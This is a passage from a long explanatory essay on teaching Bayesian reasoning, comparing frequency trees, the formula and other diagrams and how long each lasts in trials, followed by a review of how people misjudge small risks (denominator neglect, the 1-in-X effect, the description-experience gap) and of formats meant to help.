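The two-test problem requires students to add another layer to the tree. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, 80 of those have a positive mammogram, and 76 of the 80 also have a positive ultrasound scan. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, about 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of those also have a positive scan. So 76 of the 114 women with two positive results, or two in three, have cancer.

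The students found it easier to add a new layer than to add a branch for "unclear" to an existing layer. With Bayes' rule, a second test requires working through the whole formula again.

The sheets seem to have helped a good deal. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, comparable students without instruction solved only 1% and 6% of these problems when the numbers were percentages. With counts, they solved 59% of the problems with unclear results and 38% of those with two tests. However, the uninstructed students were not a randomly assigned control group. The students with a sheet could also consult it while they worked, so the experiment tests whether people can adapt a worked example in front of them, not whether they could do it from memory the next day.

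The comparison between the two methods rests on small numbers. The 40% who succeeded with a tree were 10 students out of 25, and the 18% and 22% who succeeded with the rule were 5 or 6 out of 27. The comparison suggests that the frequency method is better but doesn't establish by how much. The third group did best, but its problems already contained the counts, so its results combine the effects of format and teaching.

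Trees also become impractical as the number of tests grows. Hoffrage and colleagues calculate that a tree for ten tests, each with two possible results, would have 2,048 groups in its bottom layer, and a tree for twenty tests would have more than two million.

### Do people learn a format or a structure?

A frequency tree both replaces percentages with counts and shows how the groups fit inside one another. According to the ecological rationality account, the format effect comes from the counts, while according to the nested sets account, it comes from seeing how the groups fit together.

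In *How to train your Bayesian* (2015), Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau separated the effect of using frequencies from the effect of seeing how the groups in a problem fit together. They designed two courses around problems that gave no frequencies and did not make this structure clear. Both courses used diagrams to teach students to see the structure. One also taught them to restate the problem in frequencies, while the other kept to chances. If frequencies help in their own right, students taught to use them should have improved more.

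Fenwick and colleagues report that 64% to 74% of students' answers were correct right after either course and about 55% were correct a week later, well above the score of students who had taken neither.

Finding no difference is often weak evidence that none exists, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Sirota and colleagues therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 5 in favour of no difference, meaning the results were five times as likely if the courses worked equally well as if they didn't. Like the likelihood ratio of a medical test, a Bayes factor multiplies the odds someone held beforehand. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour no difference by 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. A reader who had been 4 to 1 against it should now be close to undecided, at 5 to 4 in favour.

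So the result supports the nested sets account of what people learn, though not overwhelmingly. It gives no reason to stop teaching with counts, since students taught that way did just as well. A supporter of ecological rationality could also reply that a chance of "18 in 1,000" inside a chance of "20 in 1,000" is effectively a natural frequency.

The finding also suggests another reading of the experiment by Hoffrage and colleagues. The students who learned Bayes' rule had neither counts nor a picture of the groups, so either could explain the tree's advantage. The safest conclusion for a teacher is that learners need to see where the denominator comes from, whatever words the course uses.

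What students have already learned also affects which method helps them most. Fenwick and colleagues describe a trial with South Korean medical students in which a course on trees and a course on the formula each led to about 86% correct answers. Students new to the subject gained more from the trees, while those who already knew the formula often did at least as well when the course built on it.

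### Correcting answers based on stereotypes

Another group of psychologists, including Esther Boissin, Nina Franiatte and Wim De Neys, teaches people to use base rates without calculation. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) used problems such as this one: A study contains 996 writers and 4 construction workers. One of them, chosen at random, is strong. Is this person more likely to be a writer or a construction worker?

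Many people answer "construction worker" because the description fits. But even if all 4 construction workers are strong and only 1 in 20 of the 996 writers is, the study contains about 50 strong writers. The two answers would be equally likely only if strength were 249 times as common among construction workers as among writers.

This task is much easier than calculating a positive predictive value. The problem includes no figure for how many writers are strong, and people only have to choose between two answers. The groups are also so unequal that a rough judgement is enough. Someone who always chose the larger group would get every problem right.

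That habit can lead to the wrong answer with a medical test. Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 50, and a test has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of 10,000 people, 200 have the condition and 198 of them test positive, as do 98 of the 9,800 who don't have it. A person who tests positive therefore has a 67% chance of having the condition, even though only 2% of people have it. The test result is strong enough evidence to outweigh the base rate, which only a calculation can show.

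The teaching is brief. Participants try three practice problems and, after each one, read a short, formula-free explanation of the correct answer and of why the other answer is tempting. A comparison group tries the same problems without reading the explanations.

Participants answer each test problem twice. They have three seconds for the first answer and must keep a pattern of dots in mind while they give it, which leaves little chance to reflect. They can take as long as they like for the second answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether the explanation changes people's first impressions or only helps them correct those impressions afterwards.

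In an English-language experiment by this group, 101 people recruited online answered as follows when the description and the base rate pointed in opposite directions:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers, taught | 27% | 75% | 48 points |
| Quick answers, untaught | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Considered answers, taught | 54% | 86% | 33 points |
| Considered answers, untaught | 60% | 70% | 11 points |

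The training effect was about 42 points for quick answers and 22 for considered ones. The taught group had more room to improve because it started lower, but it also finished with much higher scores than the other group. Most of those who improved now gave the correct answer first, without needing time to reconsider.

Franiatte and colleagues repeated the training with 147 French speakers and combined the base-rate problems with two other reasoning puzzles. The share of correct answers after people had time to think rose from 52% to 84% in the taught group and from 43% to 44% in the untaught group. The effect tended to be somewhat smaller for the base-rate problems, on which people had done better before the training. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 92% of them had a university degree.

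Teaching might simply lead people to distrust the obvious answer. The researchers checked for this with problems in which the base rate and the description agree, such as a strong person drawn from a group of 996 construction workers and 4 writers. Taught participants still got about nine in ten of these right, so they weren't just reversing their first impression. But they could also have got them right by always choosing the larger group. The experiments show that a few paragraphs can make people notice a base rate, but not that people learn to weigh it against the evidence, because none of the problems requires it.

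The improvement seems to last. Two months after the English-language experiment, 34 of the 50 taught participants returned and solved new problems of the same type. Their considered answers were 53% correct before the training, 87% immediately after it and 81% two months later. Their quick answers rose from 28% to 77% correct, then fell to 59%. The researchers retested only people who had received the training, so they could not separate lasting learning from the effect of having seen such problems before. *Boosting debiasing* reports on 120 adults who had two training sessions within a week and a third two months later. Nearly all of them benefited once they had repeated the training, and the effects were still there after two months.

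## How long training in base rates lasts

People who had learned to notice base rates in problems about writers and construction workers still did so two months later, but those problems need no calculation. Finding a positive predictive value takes five or six steps, and forgetting one makes the answer wrong. Few people need the skill on the day they learn it. The woman with her father's leaflet, for example, might have taken her course a year before he had the test. Researchers have retested students between one week and three months after courses in calculation, and the results range from near-perfect scores to almost no lasting gain.

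### Counts outlast the formula

The most encouraging results come from Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer's *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours* (2001). They taught some students to put probabilities into Bayes' rule and others to turn the probabilities into counts, using a frequency tree or grid. Fenwick and colleagues report that hardly anyone could solve the problems beforehand. Right after the course, about 60% of answers were correct in the rule group and 75% to 90% in the frequency groups. Five weeks later, the rule group's share of correct answers had fallen to around 20%, while the frequency groups still scored high.

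Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also compared a tree containing counts with a tree containing probabilities. *Explaining computation of predictive values* (Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues, 2004) reports that the results after three months were 100% correct with counts and 57% with probabilities, but that the sample was rather small and consisted mostly of medical students. No other trial has found a nearly perfect score after such a delay.

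Students didn't always forget the rule. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered a bonus for good results, students who had learned the rule stayed at about 70%. Some said in interviews that they had gone over the method in the meantime to earn the money. The drop to 20% therefore describes what happens when students don't revise the formula, and they can retain it if they have a reason to practise.

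Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage (2002), in *Teaching bayesian reasoning*, made the comparison in a classroom, with a one-hour tutorial for medical students in their first two years. Fenwick and colleagues report that 1% of the frequency group and 3% of the rule group could solve the test problem before the tutorial, and 47% and 16% could two months later. The rule group's gain of 13 percentage points is hardly more than the 10 points that untaught students gained through practice in the German trial of 515 law and medical students. The students and problems were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the hour spent on the formula may have had very little lasting effect.

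A third trial shows that testing students only on the day of training can be misleading. Ruscio (2003), in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students with written instructions, a demonstration and time for questions. Each student learned one of four methods: Bayes' rule, a frequency tree, a frequency grid or a 2 × 2 table, which sorts people by whether they have the condition and by their test result. All four groups did equally well on new problems right after training. Four weeks later, the students who had learned Bayes' rule solved fewer problems than the others and understood the reasoning less well.

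Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's explanation is that using counts reduces the mental work. It may also simply be that the frequency method is easier to reconstruct. Someone who has half forgotten it can work out the missing step by asking which of the imaginary people test positive, whereas someone who forgets the denominator in Bayes' rule has much less to help them reconstruct it.

### Filling in the diagram and losing the answer

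Steckelberg and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with the frequency method. They randomly assigned 184 students with no training in statistics to a written tutorial that used either a frequency tree or a 2 × 2 table. About three fifths of the students were at the University of Hamburg, studying subjects such as health sciences, biology and sport. The rest were at a vocational college or on in-service courses in nursing and public health. The students worked through two examples and then five problems, and could use a calculator. Four weeks later they received five new problems of similar difficulty, without the tutorial.

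On the day of the training, 58% of the students solved at least four of the five problems. Four weeks later, 26% of those who returned did so. A fifth of the students did not return, and counting them as having failed lowers the figure to 21%. The tree and the table worked equally well both times.

Steckelberg and colleagues also marked the working, which makes it possible to see where the method broke down.

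| | During the training session | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Put the numbers in the right places in the diagram | 77% | 67% |
| Used the right final calculation | 63% | 21% |
| Reached the correct answer | 66% | 29% |

(More answers than calculations are correct because the researchers also accepted right answers that students had reached by other routes.)

Most students could still sort people into groups when the test sheet gave them blanks to fill in, but they had forgotten the last step, which is to divide the true positives by everyone who tests positive. In the father's case, that is 18 out of 67, or 27%. The most common identifiable mistake after four weeks was to divide everyone with the disease by everyone who tests positive. This gives 20 out of 67, or 30%, which is close enough that it would hardly mislead him. A more dangerous mistake was to divide the true positives by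 everyone with the disease, which gives the test's sensitivity, 18 out of 20, or 90%.

Four weeks after the training session, most students had either kept the method or lost it. Of the 149 who returned, 39 solved four or five problems, 103 solved one or none, and only 7 solved two or three. In the training session, 40 of the 184 students had solved two or three. An average score would not show this split.

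The remaining benefit may be even smaller than it looks. The Hamburg students solved 29% of the problems, which were stated in natural frequencies, while people with no teaching solve about 24% of such problems. Steckelberg and colleagues had no untaught group and gave no test before the course, so nobody knows how these students would have done without it, but the results show little sign of a lasting training effect.

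### Four courses and an untaught group

The trial of 515 law and medical students gives the best estimate of how much of the training's effect lasts, because its untaught group took all the same tests. Each group had 103 students. The computer courses lasted 32 minutes on average, including about ten minutes on an exercise with individual feedback.

Two of the courses taught students to draw a diagram and fill it with counts. One used the double tree and the other used the unit square. A third course taught counts without a diagram. The fourth taught the probability tree familiar from German schools, which has percentages on its branches. Multiplying along its paths gives the same products that appear in Bayes' rule.

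For students with average school grades in mathematics, Steib and colleagues estimate that those who learned the double tree gained 57 percentage points on the day and 42 after eight weeks. Subtracting the untaught students' gains of 11 and 10 points leaves training effects of 46 and 32 points. The same subtraction for the other courses gives the following:

| Course | Training effect on the day | Training effect after eight weeks | Drew the taught diagram on the day | Drew it after eight weeks |
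|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 46 points | 32 points | 79% | 50% |
| Probability tree | 32 points | 13 points | 86% | 78% |
| Counts without a diagram | 30 points | 9 points | – | – |
| Unit square with counts | 28 points | 8 points | 58% | 22% |

The double tree kept about 70% of its effect, and the other three courses kept between 29% and 41%. Each effect is uncertain by roughly 8 points in either direction, so the ranking of those three is unreliable, but the double tree's lead is too large to be due to chance. Students who learned the double tree scored 15% correct before the course, 72% on the day of the course and 57% eight weeks later, when untaught students scored about 25%.

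Training with counts alone did no better than training with the school's probability tree, even after eight weeks. This conflicts with the earlier trials, in which the effects of training with counts clearly lasted longer than those of training with probabilities. Steib and colleagues suggest that the probability tree benefited from being a diagram and from the care experienced teachers took with the course. In the earlier trials, students who learned the formula often had no diagram to help them.

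The students' notes help to explain the double tree's success. Nearly four in five of those who had learned the probability tree could still draw it eight weeks later, probably because they knew it from school, but most of its benefit had gone. Like the students in Hamburg, they could draw the diagram but didn't know how to use it. Only half of the double-tree group still drew their diagram with counts (another 10% drew it with probabilities), but those who did could see the total number of positive tests in it. That total can't be the whole explanation, because a 2 × 2 table usually shows it too, and in Hamburg the table did no better than the ordinary tree.

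The unit square was hard to remember and hard to draw for rare conditions. The order of the steps may have added to the difficulty, because students had to divide the square using percentages before they turned to counts. Steib and colleagues point to an earlier paper-based course that used counts more fully, after which scores rose from about 10% to between 80% and 90%. If they are right, the disappointing result is due more to this version of the course than to the diagram.

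Diagrams also helped students avoid giving the sensitivity as the answer. On the day of training, the three courses with a diagram reduced this error more than the course that taught counts without one. Students in that course reduced it no more than untaught students did.

There is some evidence that students learned more than a set procedure. The courses explained only how to work out the chance that someone with a positive result has the condition, but students did about as well on test questions about negative results.

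Two features of the trial may have raised scores in all the groups. Three of the six problems in the final test had appeared in an earlier one, and students received about $75 for attending all three tests. Both also applied to the untaught students, so neither can account for the training effects.

### Who learned most

Students who were already good at mathematics generally gained more. Steib and colleagues measured earlier achievement by final school grade, on a scale from 0 to 15. Medical students averaged 12.7 and law students 9.7, which explains much of the difference between the two groups.

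When taught with counts and no diagram, students whose grades were one standard deviation above average gained about 6 points more on the day of the course than students with average grades. With the unit square, they gained about 10 points more. With the double tree, grades made no difference to the gain, which is why Steib and colleagues recommend it for learners of all abilities.

That recommendation is less well supported for lasting gains. After eight weeks, the estimated advantage of better grades in the double-tree group was about 9 points. Combining the figures for the double-tree and untaught groups gives a training effect of about 40 points for a student one standard deviation above average and about 24 for a student one standard deviation below. These estimates are rough, and the influence of grades did not differ reliably between courses at that point. Still, the weaker student's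 24 points is far more than the 4 or so that the same calculation gives for training with counts alone.

Steib and colleagues call this pattern a Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. They think people who already know more can more easily fit new ideas into what they know. The results also varied by field of study. Among the law students, the course on counts without a diagram gave no lasting advantage over no course, and the same was true of the unit square course among the medical students.

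Students' prior learning about the topic also matters, as a trial in South Korea illustrates. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*, randomly assigned 231 students at two medical schools to watch a 15-minute video on either the frequency tree or the formula. The problems gave percentages and four possible answers, and students could not use a calculator in the training session. A month later, 176 of them answered another set of questions online.

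| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency tree | 69% | 87% | 72% |
| Formula | 69% | 86% | 68% |

Both groups ended up about where they had started. Neither the tree group's rise of 4 points nor the formula group's fall of 1 point is large enough to distinguish from chance. The study had no untaught group, so practice could explain whatever small gain remained. The follow-up may also have understated what students knew, because they took it at home, unsupervised and with more distractions.

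More than half of these exceptional students answered both questions correctly before the video, so many had little left to learn. Guessing can't explain this, since it would produce about 25% correct answers. Kim and colleagues point to the fierce competition for places at South Korean medical schools. They also suggest that the payment and the exam-like computer rooms may have made the students try harder.

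About 40% of the students had never had a class on test accuracy. Among them, those who had watched the tree video scored 75% a month later, compared with 59% for those who had watched the formula video. Among students who had taken such a class, the tree group scored 71% and the formula group 74%. Many of these students kept to the method they knew. Only 28% of those who saw the tree video drew trees as it had shown them, compared with 50% of the students new to the topic. Kim and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach the tree before the formula. This is sensible advice, but it depends on dividing an already modest sample. About a quarter of the sample did not take the final test, and the researchers changed their plan of analysis after registering the trial.

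The proportional bars may help weaker students in particular. Vargas and colleagues taught Bayesian reasoning in a college course on statistics for psychologists, either with or without the bars. Students who had used the bars gave more accurate answers in the long-term test, but they had also been more accurate before the training, so part of the difference may have already existed. Students who described themselves as bad with numbers or anxious about mathematics also did better with the bars than without them. This is promising because other courses tend to leave these students behind, but it needs confirming in a trial whose groups are equally accurate before the training.

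### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Students and problems | Delay | Frequency method: on the day, then later | Comparison group: on the day, then later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer | Small groups | 5 weeks | 75–90%, still high | Rule: 60%, 20% |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage | Medical students | 2 months | 47% later | Rule: 16% later |
| Ruscio | 113 students | 4 weeks | Same as rule, then better | Rule: same, then worse |
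| Steckelberg and colleagues | 184 students without statistics; counts | 4 weeks | 66%, 29% | No untaught group |
| Kim and colleagues | 231 medical students; percentages, multiple choice | 1 month | 87%, 72% | Formula: 86%, 68% |
| Steib and colleagues | 515 law and medical students; percentages | 8 weeks | Double tree: 72%, 57%. No diagram: 56%, 34% | Untaught: 26%, 25% |

Raw scores on a delayed test are a poor guide to how long teaching lasts, because they also depend on how well students could solve the problems beforehand. The South Korean students scored 72%, the highest among the larger trials, because they were good at the problems from the beginning. Their course may have had no lasting effect. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage's students scored only 47%, but almost none of them could solve the problem before the tutorial.

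The length of the course doesn't explain much of the difference in how well students remembered the training. The Hamburg sessions lasted about an hour and the double-tree course about half as long, yet the double-tree students remembered far more after twice the delay. Their advantage probably came partly from the diagram and partly from their background. The tree used in Hamburg also had no captions to show which people each number stood for. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's tree did, and the Hamburg researchers, Steckelberg and colleagues, accept that captions might have changed their result.

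Practice between the course and the test could matter more than either. The bonus in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's experiment raised the rule group from about 20% to about 70% at the delayed test, a larger difference than the choice of teaching method made in any other trial. Some of that difference may have come from students concentrating harder during the test because of the bonus. But students who revised did so by choice and without a teacher, which suggests that a short refresher could preserve much of what a course achieves. No other trial compared students with and without a refresher.

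Chance also affects these results. If half of all students would remember a method, the share who remember it in a group of 20 could easily fall anywhere between 28% and 72%. For a group of about 100, like those in the trial of 515, the range is 40% to 60%. Ruscio had about 28 students for each method. Striking results from small trials, such as the perfect scores after three months, are therefore likely to look less striking in larger trials.

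The larger trial deserves the most weight because it had an untaught group, difficult problems and no dropouts. Its results suggest that a single half-hour course can still have a substantial benefit two months later if it teaches a good diagram, but that most of the benefit disappears with a less suitable method. The benefit of teaching the frequency method usually lasts longer than that of teaching the formula, but using counts alone doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit.

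### From students to the public

Nearly all the participants in these trials were students, and many were future doctors. Steib and colleagues argue that their results should also apply in schools, because earlier research found that experts and lay people do about equally well on such problems and benefit equally from natural frequencies. But that research was about reading problems in a helpful format. Learning and remembering a method is a different task, and in their own trial, how well people did it depended on their mathematical background. Even law students whose grades were below the trial's average have probably had more success with school mathematics than most adults.

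The Hamburg students were the closest of these groups to the general public, and they forgot the most. They were still better educated than average, since nearly three quarters had spent more than twelve years at school. Steckelberg and colleagues expect people without the qualifications for university to do worse.

These trials also tested people no more than about three months after a course, while a person might have a first mammogram at 50 and an unclear result at 58. Steib and colleagues call for tests about a year after teaching. Until someone runs them, a hospital that wants patients to work out such figures would be unwise to rely on their memory of a lesson. It could give them a worked example to keep, with the final division written out, because the Hamburg students lost that step first.

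## Judging how small a small probability is

Calculating a probability and judging its size are separate skills. A patient who uses the hospital's worked example may correctly calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000 and still not know whether to worry. That risk is a hundred times as large as 1 in 100,000, though both sound tiny. In a town of 100,000 people, the larger risk would harm about 100 residents and the smaller about one.

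Lessons on base rates stop once the student has calculated a probability, so they do little to teach the second skill, judging how small that probability is. Psychologists have mostly studied this skill by cataloguing the mistakes people make, some of which bias judgment in opposite directions.

### Counting the harmed and forgetting the exposed

In a risk such as 3 in 1,000, the numerator is the number of people harmed and the denominator is the number exposed. Denominator neglect is the habit of giving the numerator more weight than the denominator. In the classic demonstration, people win if they draw a red jelly bean, and they can draw from a tray with 3 red beans among 10 or from one with 30 among 100. The chances are the same, so choices should split about evenly, but most people prefer the tray with 30.

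The habit of looking only at the numerator matters more when a report leaves out the denominator. In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Bonner and Newell (2008) ask which sounds worse, 100 people dying from cancer every day or 36,500 dying every year. Someone who looks only at the numerator will pick the yearly figure, although the two are equal. *Frequency or total number*, a study on Covid-19, found that people who saw only the total number of cases overestimated how common infection was, and that adding the proportion infected made the risk seem smaller. Its support for denominator neglect was qualified, because when the same risk appeared with different denominators, people seemed to react only if the denominators were in different broad bands, such as below 1,000 and above 10,000.

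People can also notice the denominator but draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives the example of comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700. Some readers think 1 in 700 is the higher risk because 700 is the bigger number.

A third mistake is to think a threat is less likely to strike you when more people are exposed to it. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, confirmed an earlier finding that people do this even when the researchers state the probability. Simply telling people to "look at the denominator" could therefore make some of them worse at judging a risk.

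### Why 1 in 20 can seem likelier than 5 in 100

Many experiments have found that people judge an event more likely when its probability is written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 20, than when the same probability is written with a larger numerator, such as 5 in 100. This 1-in-X effect is the opposite of what denominator neglect predicts, which is that 5 in 100 will seem more likely because 5 is more than 1. In one study, more people said they would cancel a trip when the chance of catching an infectious disease at the destination was given as "1 in 13" than when it was given as "10 in 130".

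People lose nothing by saying that a risk seems large, so Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, tested the formats with real money in four online studies with 1,039 people. Each participant received £1 and then chose between giving up 5 pence for certain and playing a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. On average, both options cost 5 pence. Fewer people played the lottery when the chance of losing was described as 1 in 20 than when it was described as 5 in 100.

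The effect persisted when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better deal on average, but it disappeared at 7 pence. So the format can change a close decision, though in this case a difference of 2 pence overrode it. Nobody knows whether the effect would be as easy to override when the possible loss is an illness.

Pighin and colleagues report no settled explanation for the 1-in-X effect. One suggestion is that a single case is easier to imagine, so "1 in 20" makes readers think of one unlucky person while "5 in 100" reads as a statistic. No one has worked out when this effect is stronger than denominator neglect. A leaflet writer therefore can't predict whether a given fraction will make a risk seem larger or smaller, which is a good reason to avoid mixing the two styles on one page.

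### Fear and insensitivity to probability

Some harms are so unpleasant to think about that their probability hardly seems to matter. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The researchers set the chance of the bad outcome at 1% or 99%. Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, give the median answers:

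| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance is 99 times greater in the second column. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. The figures for money aren't perfect either, since a 1% chance of losing $20 is an average loss of 20 cents.

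The comparison isn't quite fair to the people who feared the shock, because few people have ever had to put a price on one, while everyone knows what $20 is worth. All the choices were also hypothetical. Some of the flatness in their answers may come from not knowing what to answer.

Heard and Rakow looked for the same pattern in the kind of risk information the public sees. They showed 85 psychology students graphs of how a relative risk rises with exposure. The curves were identical, but half the graphs described lung cancer among smokers and the other half described car crashes among speeding drivers. The students rated cancer as the greater risk overall, but their ratings rose less between the lower and higher points on the curve for cancer than for crashes. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because someone who has already rated cancer near the top of the scale can't go much higher.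 In a second study, with 100 people, the difference between cancer and crashes was larger when participants read the risks one at a time in writing than when they saw a graph. A graph shows the lower and higher risks side by side, so readers can see that one is bigger even if both are frightening.

### Rare events on paper and in life

The probabilities discussed so far were all written down. People learn about most everyday dangers without numbers, by crossing roads or eating shellfish and seeing what happens, and they make different choices when they learn this way than when they read a probability.

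Researchers compare the two ways of learning with simple gambles. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the certain loss. When people read this description, most take the certain loss. Other participants see only two unlabelled buttons, which they can press as often as they like to see their outcomes before making one choice that counts. Most of them choose the gamble.

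People who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn from their own sample of outcomes tend to choose as if it were less likely. This difference is called the description–experience gap. For events with a probability of 5% or less, the gap averages 13.3 percentage points. Across all probabilities, it averages 18.7 points when one option is safe and the other risky, and 7 points when both are risky. Hertwig and Wulff stress the words "as if" because the experiments record choices, not how much weight people gave to a probability.

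Small samples explain a good part of the gap. Suppose a harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and someone has seen 100 cases. The chance that none of them involved the harm is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. Of 1,000 people with 100 cases each, about 905 have never seen the harm, about 90 have seen it once and about 5 have seen it more than once. The average across all 1,000 people is correct, but no individual has an accurate sample. Most have seen a rate of zero, and nearly all the rest a rate of 1 in 100, which is ten times too high.

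Personal experience is even less help in telling one small probability from another. If the harm had a probability of 1 in 100,000, 99.9% of people would not see it in 100 cases. A nurse who has given a drug to 100 patients without trouble has learned almost nothing about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### When more information leads to more risk

*Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) reports three experiments in which showing people what happened to everyone else led them to underrate rare harms even more. This information should help if people underrate rare harms because their own samples are too small. For example, a tourist who has spent three healthy days in a region with a tropical disease could look up how many other visitors fell ill that week.

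The participants, all students, saw a screen with two areas of 130 buttons each and made 200 button presses. A press usually cost 2 pennies in the safe area and 1 in the risky area. But one press in 200 in the risky area cost 200 pennies, while the rare loss in the safe area was only 8. The average cost was about 2 pennies a press in both areas. These probabilities and losses stayed on the screen throughout, so participants didn't have to discover them.

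The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group saw only the results of their own presses. A second group also saw, on every other turn, the result that one randomly chosen button in each area would have given. The third group also saw a summary of all 130 buttons in each area, such as "129 lost 1 and 1 lost 200".

Students who saw full summaries chose the risky area more often than students who saw none, even though the summaries should have made the rare loss hard to overlook. With 130 buttons and a 1 in 200 chance of losing 200 pennies, about 48% of the summaries would include at least one such loss, so a student who saw 100 summaries would read about one dozens of times.

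| Experiment | Students | Conditions | Rise in risky choices: one random outcome | Rise in risky choices: full summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | Information about both areas | 39% | 34% |
| 2 | 93 | Information about the risky area only; start deep in the safe area | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 70 | As in 2, but with a rare loss of 300 and 400 presses | 22% | 16% |

Yechiam and colleagues think people go by how often each outcome occurs and pay too little attention to how bad it is. A summary with one disaster contains 129 reminders that the risky area is usually cheaper. In the first experiment, students took slightly less risk after a summary with a big loss. This doesn't fit the gambler's fallacy, which would have led them to think that a big loss had just happened and so wouldn't happen again soon. Two or more big losses had no more effect than one, as if the students noticed only whether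 any had occurred.

The first experiment also included a version in which the risky area had frequent small losses instead of rare large ones. Summaries made no difference there, which suggests the effect is specific to rare harms.

The evidence is weaker in the later experiments. If information had no effect, differences between the groups as large as those in experiments 2 and 3 would turn up by chance nearly one time in ten. Pooling the two experiments lowers that to about one in twenty. The difference was in the same direction in all three experiments and in a small repeat of the first, in which 36 people could press any button. In that repeat, the share of risky choices rose from 52% without extra information to 77% with full summaries.

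The extra risk-taking also wasn't always a mistake. In the first two experiments, the risky area was no worse on average. It cost more only in the third, about 2.5 cents a press against 2, and there the full summary alone didn't raise risk-taking by a statistically reliable amount. The students were also making hundreds of choices about pennies, whereas a traveller might read one summary before one trip. Yechiam and colleagues say that summaries might work differently on people with no experience of their own.

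Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who publishes maps of road accidents or daily case counts to make people more careful. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California partly prompted the research by Yechiam and colleagues. After the earthquake, publicity about where and how often earthquakes occur coincided with lower estimates of the risk among people insuring their homes. The usual explanation is that these people had overestimated the danger and the information corrected their mistake. The laboratory results show that information might lower estimates even when people already know the true probability.

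### What helps

The simplest remedy is to give every risk the same denominator. Instead of 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, a leaflet can print 200 and 143 in 100,000, so the larger number belongs to the larger risk. Readers can convert a risk themselves by dividing 100,000 by the number after "1 in". A shared denominator also avoids the 1-in-X effect, unless one of the risks is exactly 1 in 100,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* says counts may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Most people would find 2 in 100,000 easier to read than 0.002%.

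Pictures that show everyone exposed to a risk should help with denominator neglect, because the people who escape harm are as visible as those who don't. But in one of the lottery studies, Pighin and colleagues showed participants all the tickets, with the losing ones marked, and people were still more reluctant to play when the chance was 1 in 20. Such pictures also become unwieldy for rare harms. With one dot per square millimetre, a picture of 1 person in 100,000 would be about 32 centimetres on each side, and the reader would have to search for the dot representing the person harmed.

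Number lines take less space, and they show each risk as a position, as on a ruler, so the reader can compare distances without keeping track of two whole numbers. In *Leveraging Math Cognition to Combat Health Innumeracy*, Thompson, Mielicki and colleagues link errors with health statistics to natural number bias, the tendency to treat the parts of a fraction as separate whole numbers. In *Number Lines Can Be More Effective at Facilitating Adults’ Performance*, Mielicki, Fitzsimmons and colleagues found that number lines can help college students more than icon arrays (grids of little figures) or risk ladders (lists of risks in order of size).

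All of these are changes of format. *Worked Examples and Number Lines Improve U.S. Adults’ Understanding of Health Risks* (Fitzsimmons, Sidney and colleagues, 2023) reports a large trial that went further and tried to teach people to compare risks. The researchers randomly assigned 883 American adults to study worked examples (problems with the solution set out in steps) with number lines, while another 949 served as controls. The taught group did better on health problems that came with a number line, and also on a new problem without one, which is a training effect.

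One day later the difference had gone, and most people in both groups answered correctly. Fitzsimmons and colleagues suggest that attrition may be responsible, because the participants who returned had better mathematical skills and more positive attitudes to mathematics than those who did not. If people who struggle with such problems drop out of both groups, those who remain will do well with or without a lesson, and a real benefit will be hard to detect.

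The explanation is plausible, but the lesson's effect may also have worn off overnight, or the controls may have learned from the first day's problems. Among people who showed that they had learned from the lesson, a small benefit remained the next day. That comparison is less trustworthy than the main one because those people were selected for their success, so the groups compared were no longer determined by random assignment alone.

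Ordinary number lines also can't show the rarest harms clearly. On a 30-centimetre line from 0 to 1, a probability of 1 in 1,000 lies 0.3 millimetres from the end, and 1 in 100,000 is indistinguishable from zero. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a logarithmic scale instead, on which each step up means ten times less likely. The score is −log₁₀(p), where p is the probability, so 1 in 1,000 scores 3 and 1 in 100,000 scores 5. Familiar events serve as landmarks. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball lottery scores 8.1. However, 3 and 5 look close together, and a reader who doesn't know that each step is tenfold will miss the hundredfold difference in probability.

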